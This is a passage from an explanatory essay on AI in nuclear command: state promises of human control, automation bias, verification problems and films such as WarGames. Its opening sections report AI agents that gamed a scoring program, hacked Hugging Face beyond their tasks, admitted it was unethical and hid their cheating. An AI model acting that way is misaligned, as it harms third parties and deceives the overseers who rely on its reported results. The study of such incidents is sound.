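Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly organized themselves. A few coordinators assigned work to hundreds of others, and the agents adopted simple rules for who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. Some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

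The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about how the scoring program worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time quickly joined the attack. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that it was unethical and outside their task, but they also expressed a wish to help their "peers". At least one agent refused to join, calling the activity malicious in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

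Much of this effort rested on the mistaken assumption that the scoring program would check how the agents got their answers. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but they went to great lengths to disguise their cheating, even though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Cooperation made the agents more capable but did not correct their shared error. Two nuclear systems could likewise agree on a false alarm.

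Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

All four conditions held in this case. The agents had a channel, and they understood each other's terse messages with little explanation. Their tasks differed, but one scoring program would grade them all, so they shared an interest in fooling it. That shared interest is a problem for the part of Drexler's argument that relies on separate tasks. The case fits the part that relies on variety, because the agents varied so little. About 95 percent of those in the attack were copies of one model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's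 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

That similarity probably also explains much of the trust. METR suggests that the agents understood each other so easily because they were the same or similar systems working on similar tasks. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken requests from strangers as instructions. The agents found it harder to trust each other as the group grew. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, some began to demand proof of who had sent a message.

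OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate and could remove confidential material from the report. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze it. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The totals are probably sound, since they come from a large collection of messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators were less sure of their account of the agents' reasoning.

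Two rival command systems would lack nearly all the conditions that made cooperation easy for these agents. The agents had one owner, ran on shared equipment, and were mostly copies of each other, and none had the job of defeating another. They wanted each other's help with a test, and there is no evidence that they aimed to control people. The difference would shrink if two rival states built their command systems on the same underlying model, because either one had stolen it from the other or both had adapted a model that anyone could download.

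## What does AI do in nuclear command today, and what have states promised?

AI already analyses data for the military command in charge of American nuclear forces, but there is no public evidence that any state lets it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over that decision. They have been less clear about whether humans must also control the warnings, assessments and options given to the person who decides.

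### Uses, plans and guesses

Governments keep most details of how they use AI in nuclear command secret. Lin (2025), a Stanford researcher who works on technology and national security, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that outsiders do not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Lin also points out that the term covers a wide range of uses, including uncontroversial ones such as a word processor completing a phrase in an officer's report about missiles. A claim that nuclear command uses AI therefore means little unless it specifies the task.

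The best-documented use of AI is analysing intelligence and other data. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they helped interpret "vast data streams" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). This is good evidence that the command uses AI, but it does not show that AI interprets missile warnings, because Strategic Command also has work outside nuclear forces, such as operations in the electromagnetic spectrum.

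The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites job advertisements from military contractors. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, and Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher to bring AI into the deterrence mission. These advertisements show what the companies hope to build, which may be years away from anything officers use.

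Work also continues on defending nuclear command networks against hackers, which Scharre and Depp (2026) cited as an example of progress in a June 2026 interview with the website War on the Rocks. But they judged that nuclear uses of AI in general were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support analysis and planning for the war with Iran.

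Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* gave a more urgent account. Isabelle Williams wrote that AI was already helping with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, meaning the weapons and everything that serves them. Her examples come from conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

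These accounts are compatible. Even if nuclear AI is a low priority for the Pentagon, software bought for other purposes can bring AI into nuclear decisions, because the same assessment of an enemy's intentions may inform both conventional and nuclear decisions.

Most of the public evidence on AI in early warning concerns systems still being developed or planned. American systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology, announced plans for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data.

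Less is public about other countries. In a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe China's growing network of warning radars and satellites and India's interest in buying long-range radars from Russia. They found no direct connection between AI and either effort, although many nuclear-armed states have explored using AI for early warning.

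Planning takes place both long before a war and during one. Lin suggests that software could find the best flight path for a cruise missile in peacetime, when people have time to check the result. The Pentagon has a more ambitious plan, published in 2022, to link sensors and commanders across all its services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that AI would organize and analyse the incoming information, and that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command to the network. In 2025 Congress's auditors were still recommending that the Pentagon develop a way to measure its progress. Kimball warns that software might one day give a president new target options in the middle of a nuclear war, but this use has not been documented.

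Maintenance is the least worrying use of AI. Software can predict when a missile or bomber part will fail so that crews can replace it beforehand, and a wrong prediction usually just wastes a spare part. Lin thinks armed forces could gain experience with AI in maintenance before trying anything riskier.

No government has publicly adopted a plan to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Perimeter probably still leaves that decision to officers. But Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American dead hand that would have let AI order a strike, so Lin goes too far in writing that nobody has seriously proposed giving the decision to a computer.

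### How advice can shape a decision

A person can make the final decision and still have little influence over it. Lin imagines a chain of AI systems that takes in satellite and radar data and, with no people involved, produces a confident recommendation for the national leader to approve or reject. The leader is a human in the loop, but knows about the attack only through the system whose advice he or she has to judge.

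People in that position often go along with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured it in students performing a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that pointed out problems and recommended actions, and the others had only the gauges.

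When the computer failed to mention a problem, students using it missed the problem about 41 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for students without the computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges were always accurate and contradicted the advice. They probably stopped checking the gauges because the computer was usually right.

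Unlike students in a laboratory, warning officers train for years and know that false alarms happen. A more recent experiment suggests that experience matters. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore protect warning officers from relying too much on AI, but perhaps not a president, who may have had only a few briefings on the system.

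Advice can also narrow a decision by leaving options out, as when a navigation program offers a driver three routes but never suggests taking the train. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) raises the concern that commanders under pressure will receive a menu of responses that lacks the more creative ones. For example, a list of three possible strikes might not include telephoning the other side's leader. The commander would still have a real choice, but the software or its designers would already have made the larger choice of which options to list.

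The time a leader has to decide affects whether anyone can question the advice. In May 2025, during a conflict with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an airbase near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had an interest in making the attack sound reckless. But if he was even roughly right, Pakistan has a strong reason to let software make the first assessment, as Su and colleagues point out. The AI guided conventional missiles and had no connection to either side's nuclear command.

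Faster analysis could instead give leaders more time to think, since they would receive the same assessment earlier. But if commanders respond to a faster warning system by planning a faster launch, the president gets no extra time.

A display that combines many sources can also hide how weak some of them are. According to Kimball, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in 2025 that such a display might give leaders "false confidence". An enemy could make the problem worse by planting false data in the system's training data. Officers might not discover the sabotage, because even the engineers who build modern AI models often cannot explain a model's conclusions.

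None of these effects requires anyone to hand over the launch decision, and each new tool may look harmless by itself. In October 2026, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said AI was spreading into so many areas that it was hard to tell "at which point we're actually really losing control" (ETV Bharat, *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, 2026).

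### Could AI make warning safer?

Agahi argues that AI could prevent some false alarms. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, or combine several kinds of sensor data faster than analysts can. It could also look for odd patterns in the sensors' readings and alert operators when a device had probably failed. Such a check might have caught the faulty NORAD chip in 1980.

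The sensor in the earlier example, which gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, produces about 100 false alarms and one real one over 100,000 days. If an AI filter removed 90 of the false alarms and never rejected a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real would rise from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. That is a large improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

Automation bias could cancel the benefit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers used to believe 5 of the 100 false alarms. If they trust the improved system enough to believe 65 percent of the ten that remain, they will believe six or seven. They will believe fewer false alarms than before only if they reject more than half of those ten, and they have less reason to doubt an alarm as the system improves.

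Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. A realistic exercise produces the same data as an attack, so somebody has to consider more than the sensor data and judge whether an attack is plausible. But software that checked the satellites and radars separately would probably have rejected the alarm.

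A harder problem is that nobody can test such a system on the event it is meant to detect. Engineers have data from many missile tests, but Wiener's objection that there are no real nuclear wars to learn from still holds. Lin considers AI less risky when people can check its answers against known facts. They can do this for a program that recognizes rocket exhaust, but not for one that judges whether an enemy means to start a war.

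Companies are selling predictions about enemies' behaviour. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate, according to The New Republic. The company says it once helped to calm tension between India and Pakistan by recognizing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. One success reported by the seller is weak evidence of how the software would perform in another crisis.

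AI could also help keep nuclear weapons away from the wrong people. The Pentagon continuously checks staff who work with them for signs of debt, drug use or security violations. Lin suggests that software could go through the records and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help confirm an employee's identity at the entrance, for example from the way they walk. A mistake in either task might put an employee under unfair suspicion or delay them at a door, and people would have time to correct it.

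### What the promises cover

In 2021 a US government commission on AI recommended that the United States and its rivals affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Several of these countries have since made statements to that effect, but their wording differs, as the Arms Control Association's collection shows.

| Statement | Key words | What people must control |
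|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons; the information is not mentioned |
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | The information and the carrying out of the decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
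| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | The carrying out of the decision |
| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility, and control of "relevant weapons systems" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | The information and the carrying out of the decision |
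| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |

These promises differ on whether they would allow Lin's automated chain from sensor to recommendation. The statement by Biden and Xi would allow it, since a person still makes the decision, and so would India's. The clause quoted from section 1638 would also allow it, as long as a person carried out the President's order. The joint American, British and French text of 2022 seems to forbid it, because nobody is involved in producing the information. That text is the strongest of these promises, though it does not define "critical" or explain how closely a person must be involved.

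The American wording has loosened slightly since 2022. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The 2026 report promises a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions, but omits "all actions critical to". A single analyst passing on an AI system's assessment might satisfy the new version. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the omission may have been meant only to shorten the sentence.

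In 2023 the US State Department drafted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that repeated the 2022 promise almost word for word. Kimball notes that the published version leaves that promise out.

France repeated the 2022 promise in its own report to the 2026 conference. Britain, France, the United States and Pakistan also endorsed a non-binding document at a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The document called human control over the information and the decision "especially crucial". Pakistan's separate statement is more cautious than it looks, because it describes human control as a principle Pakistan supports and urges others to adopt. India made its own statement through its foreign secretary at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

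Russia's promise is the hardest to interpret. A "decisive role" for people "in the field of nuclear weapons" could cover every step from the first radar signal to the launch, or only the last one. The promise is consistent with Perimeter, provided that officers in the bunker still decide whether to launch. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That criticism is fair, but the wording in Russia's own report is no more precise.

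The association's list contains no statement from Israel or North Korea. A new government could change any of the listed statements except section 1638, which Congress would have to amend. Even that section provides only that the use of AI "should not compromise" human action, and the quoted clause sets no penalty. Two American senators have since proposed bills. According to The New Republic, Kirsten Gillibrand's would require a human in the loop for AI targeting and control systems, and Elissa Slotkin's would ban the use of AI in launching a nuclear first strike.

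### Votes and talks

Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution to turn these separate promises into a common demand. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

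The nine states that voted against the resolution were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of them have nuclear weapons. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

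Three of the governments that opposed the resolution had promised something similar in 2022. The resolution, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes part of their promise with approval. But it goes further by demanding human control over the whole nuclear command system, not only over the actions that a government considers critical. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice and to inform international forums about them, as far as their security allows.

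The text also says several times that these measures apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear states often resist when others set the terms. A vote against the resolution therefore doesn't imply support for automated launch, but it does show that these states would not accept this text even though General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

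The same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI with far more support, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, which Kimball calls inconclusive.

The nuclear resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. By then, the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the American and Russian reports appeared, had ended without a consensus document. It was the third review conference in a row to do so.

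On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. They warned about AI in command and communications, and also in early warning, which supplies the information behind a decision. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty conference, and none has joined the treaty.

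The nuclear powers have been more willing to pay for discussion than to accept rules. All five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped fund a UNIDIR centre on AI and security, which opened in the summer of 2026. In October it launched a forum for governments, companies and researchers to discuss military AI, though Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

The United States and China have also begun to talk directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ETV Bharat describes the channel as an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. It could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks and the other took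 it for an attack. Shortly before the summit, Kimball had asked for high-level talks specifically on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

### What could anyone check?

Inspectors could check very little of what these governments have promised. Older arms control agreements limited things that satellites could see or instruments could measure. Fujimoto and Benz, of an American national laboratory, cite the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

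No instrument can do the same for a computer program. Lin points out that satellites cannot detect software, and that an inspector beside a computer cannot tell what it does without reading the running code. A government could cheat by disguising the code or changing it after the inspectors left. Even honest access might not be enough, because nobody can yet prove from a model's weights how it will behave. Schwartz and Horowitz found that a state would find it as hard to prove that it had an automatic launch system as to prove that it had none.

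Kimball's proposal for "firebreaks" partly avoids this difficulty. A firebreak in nuclear command would be a barrier that no automated process could cross without human approval. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the equipment that launches missiles. Engineers can confirm that there is no connection without understanding how the AI works.

A rival's inspectors would still have to visit some of the most secret rooms in the country, and they could not rule out a hidden connection. The barrier also would not stop a person from reading a false assessment on a screen and believing it. Kimball therefore also wants a ban on AI software that selects nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. Verifying that ban would raise the same problem of checking code.

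The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that each nuclear state conduct fail-safe reviews of its own systems. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a weapon might go off by accident, by mistake or without authorization. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that a system will behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. In new reviews, reviewers would have to find out where AI is already in use and what might go wrong when several systems interact.

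A government can begin such a review without trusting its rivals or showing them anything, but for that reason the review would do little to reassure them. Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts. States could describe their safeguards in general terms without revealing the code, but other countries would still be unable to verify much of the description.

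The main objection to a binding agreement is that compliance would be hard to check. Lin concludes that states should not rely on such an agreement to protect them from a rival's AI. A country that complied might give up a useful capability that its rival secretly kept. This argument is strongest for AI that could find submarines or mobile missiles, because cheating would bring a real military advantage.

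The objection is weaker for a rule against letting AI order a launch. Every government has its own reason to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so it may keep such a rule even when nobody is checking. Lin himself thinks countries can do more to control the risks from their own systems than those from a rival's. But a state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might see an advantage in cheating. It could secretly prepare an automatic mode and switch it on only in a crisis.

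Fujimoto and Benz note that arms control negotiations are slow, while AI changes quickly and private companies lead its development. An agreement that described particular kinds of software might be out of date before anyone signed it. A rule about what systems may do, such as "no system may send a launch order without a person's approval", would last longer because it would apply to any future software. But it would not settle how much of the information behind that approval may come from a machine, a question the 2022 promise raised and left open.

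## Did Colossus and similar stories change what people believed?

There is no good evidence that *Colossus* changed many people's beliefs about computers or nuclear weapons. Few people saw the film in 1970, and Wiener had given a similar warning before the novel appeared. *WarGames*, a hit film of 1983, helped change American policy, but that policy dealt with people breaking into computers rather than computers launching missiles. Studies suggest that films give people vivid pictures of dangerous AI but have little measurable effect on most people's opinions about real weapons.

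### Stories about war computers

Most of the famous stories about computers and nuclear war have no alliance between rival machines. The earliest famous story that resembles *Colossus*, Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), has no nuclear weapons. In it, four great computers called the Machines each run the economy of one region of a united world. When small errors appear in their plans, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making them deliberately, to ease their human opponents out of positions of influence. The Machines have concluded that humanity would be worse off without them. All four work to the same end, but their regions are at peace, so none has to make a deal with an enemy's machine.

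Two films from 1964 are about accidental war. In *Fail-Safe*, based on a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a technical fault sends American bombers an order to attack Moscow, and nobody can call them back. The American and Soviet leaders cooperate by telephone to try to stop them. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general orders the attack, and a Soviet doomsday machine responds automatically. The machine works as designed, but its builders had not yet told anyone it existed.

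Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" appeared in 1967, a year after Jones's novel. The United States, Russia and China each build a computer to manage a world war too complicated for people. The machines merge into one, which becomes conscious and kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for the next century. It hates people and wants nothing from them, unlike Colossus, which makes demands and keeps its promises to those who obey.

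*WarGames* begins with a drill in which many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys. Engineers replace them with a computer called WOPR. A teenager who thinks he has reached a games company starts a simulated war on it, and the simulation appears on NORAD's screens as a real attack, much as a test did in November 1979. NORAD's officers hold off on striking back, then hear that the bases supposedly under attack are unharmed. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles by itself, and stops only after it has played out every possible war and found no winner.

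In *The Terminator* (1984), an American defence computer called Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet fired at Russia because it knew that Russian retaliation would kill its enemies at home. This is an example of coupling because Skynet uses the other side's response, though it doesn't need a Russian partner. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a single AI, the Entity, breaks into the nuclear states' arsenals one after another.

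| Story | People delegate launch authority | Machine departs from what people intended | Rival machines cooperate | Machines coerce people with the weapons | Nobody can switch them off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | No, they run the economy | Yes | Partly, but their regions are not enemies | No | In effect, because people depend on them |
| *Fail-Safe* (1962, film 1964) | No, but equipment sends the attack order | No, it breaks down | No | No | Nobody can recall the bombers |
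| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Colossus* (1966, film 1970) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | They hand over the running of the war | Yes | Yes, they merge | No, it kills and tortures | Yes |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, until it stops by itself |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Yes | Yes | No | No, it exterminates | Yes, until people defeat it in a war |
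| *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | No, it breaks in | Yes | No | Mostly no, it plans destruction | Yes, until people trap it |

Only *Colossus* and Ellison's story clearly show rival war computers joining together, and only *Colossus* contains all five steps. None of the most widely seen films in the table includes such an alliance. People whose idea of AI and nuclear war came from *WarGames* or *The Terminator* would have learned to fear a single machine rather than an alliance between two.

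### A small audience and a long life

*Colossus* opened in a single New York cinema in May 1970, with no publicity, and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August under the title *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In October it played on 37 screens in New York and took a disappointing $150,000. The film cost $2 million to make, and the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked reported a total of $308,828.

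*WarGames* took $124.6 million worldwide, about 400 times what *Variety* recorded for *Colossus*. That ratio overstates the gap, because *Variety* counted only some theatres and ticket prices roughly doubled between the two films. But even if those theatres took only a tenth of *Colossus*'s receipts, *WarGames* would still have earned about 20 times as much after adjusting for ticket prices.

Critics who saw *Colossus* mostly liked it. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* found it funny and unpretentious, and recommended it to people who wanted to go to the cinema but had no particular film in mind. He treated it as entertainment rather than a warning. Control Data Corporation, a computer manufacturer, reportedly lent the production $4.8 million worth of equipment for publicity. If so, the company expected customers to still think well of computers after seeing a film in which one enslaves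 the world.

The film's reputation grew among existing science fiction fans. It was nominated in 1971 for a Hugo, one of the genre's main awards. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. It came out on videotape in 1988, on DVD in 2004 and in a restored version in 2018. Ron Howard planned a remake starring Will Smith, and a succession of writers worked on it, but the project reportedly fell through.

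Television and home video must have brought *Colossus* many more viewers than cinemas did, and box-office figures don't count them. The film could also have influenced people indirectly, through writers and programmers who remembered it. Either kind of influence would be hard to measure, and fans' admiration is weak evidence of it. Among films, *WarGames* has the best claim to have affected what officials did.

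### Reagan watches WarGames

President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and described the plot at length. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers.

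Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to Kaplan, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies. Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

Vessey could answer so quickly because people in the government already knew about the problem. He had passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Latham knew that the NSA had been getting into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. His friend Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could roam through a shared network.

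Ware had also advised the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, who asked him whether a teenager could plausibly reach NORAD's computer by telephone. He told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. The film brought the President a warning that the Pentagon had mostly ignored for 16 years.

The President saw *WarGames* so soon because Lasker's family was friends with the Reagans, a connection few other screenwriters had. As a boy, Lasker served the Reagans snacks at his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, he recalls seeing Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the film opened, then calling her office to arrange the screening.

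### What the documents show about cause

Government papers from 1983 are consistent with this story but do not prove it. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains a draft of the directive and its routing sheet. According to the sheet, dated 7 September, a National Security Council staff member had set up a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan questioned Vessey. By its second meeting, the draft also covered computers, which the official who wrote the sheet called a significant change in the policy's scope.

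The change and its timing are what one would expect if Reagan's question made a difference, but the papers mention neither the question nor the film. The government also had ordinary reasons to add computers while it was revising its six-year-old communications policy in 1983. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives one: advances in microelectronics were erasing the distinction between sending information and processing it.

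*WarGames* most likely brought forward a policy that specialists already wanted. Reagan's interest made it harder for busy officials to ignore the specialists. Without the film, the government would probably have issued a similar policy eventually, though nobody can say when, or whether a president would have taken a personal interest.

*WarGames* is about a boy who breaks into a military computer and engineers who have let that computer replace the officers who held the launch keys. The directive, NSDD-145, deals only with the break-in. It lists interception, unauthorized access and foreign intelligence as the dangers, and orders agencies to secure systems that hold classified information. The published text, with at least one paragraph redacted, does not mention nuclear weapons or who should decide to launch them.

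The writers had cared about that second subject, and General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, apparently had too. Lasker told MEL Magazine that Hartinger liked the film's message about keeping people in the loop and complained to the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to speed things up by taking people out. This is one man's memory of a conversation some forty years earlier, but it suggests that the film repeated a view Hartinger already held.

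David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the film's hero, makes a much bigger claim in the same article. He thinks the film led the Americans and the Russians to take weapons systems offline and put more people in the loop. The directive contains nothing to support this, and Lewis offers no other evidence.

Mark Weinberg, a White House press aide who was at the screening, remembers a sobered silence when the film ended, until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. He believes the film reinforced Reagan's wish to get rid of nuclear weapons, but he rejects the idea that films changed Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union, because Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Weinberg is a loyal former aide, so he has a reason to say that Reagan did not take his policies from Hollywood. But the dates support him on one point, since Reagan announced his plan for a missile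 shield in March 1983, before he saw the film.

Science fiction may also have encouraged the shield. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle had directly inspired Reagan's thinking about it. If Bankston is right, stories both warned Reagan about automation and pushed him towards it, since the shield would rely heavily on computers. The writers of *WarGames* had considered a plot about a space laser controlled by an intelligent program, but dropped it as too speculative.

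Congress responded to *WarGames* more openly than the White House did. Bankston says that committees considering laws against hacking in 1984 watched clips from the film and were told it was a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, still the main American anti-hacking law. Congress also passed a law to undo part of NSDD-145, because Representative Jack Brooks of Texas did not want the NSA, an agency for spying on foreigners, to oversee the computers of American citizens and businesses.

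### Biden and the Entity

There is much less evidence about a more recent president. In October 2023, the Associated Press reported that President Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, an AI that sinks a submarine in the opening scenes, returns in the sequel, *The Final Reckoning*. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, said that if the president was not already concerned about AI, it gave him plenty more to worry about.

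*Dead Reckoning* probably did not cause Biden's executive order on AI, although the report appeared as he signed it. The film reached American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July the White House announced that it was already developing an order. The film also cannot explain the American promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, which dates from 2022.

Reagan's case includes a question, a named official who had to answer it, and a directive that followed. Biden's case has only a remark by an aide, Reed. That remark is decent evidence that the film held the President's attention, and the film may well have made the danger more vivid to him, but the remark is not evidence that the order would have been different if he had chosen another film.

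### Do films change public opinion?

Researchers have more evidence about the public, though little of it concerns nuclear weapons. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published the best-known experiment in 2018 and summarized it for the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before being asked about autonomous weapons and half answered afterwards, to test whether a reminder of such films makes people more hostile to these weapons.

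In the 2018 experiment, answering questions about films first did not make people more opposed to autonomous weapons overall. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that the phrase did not increase support for a ban, and she concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had. The experiment did find an effect among the heaviest viewers of science fiction, who were more opposed to the weapons than other people, and more opposed still if they had just answered the questions about films.

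Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition comes from real worries about the weapons. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. With 500 people in each half, a difference of up to about six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

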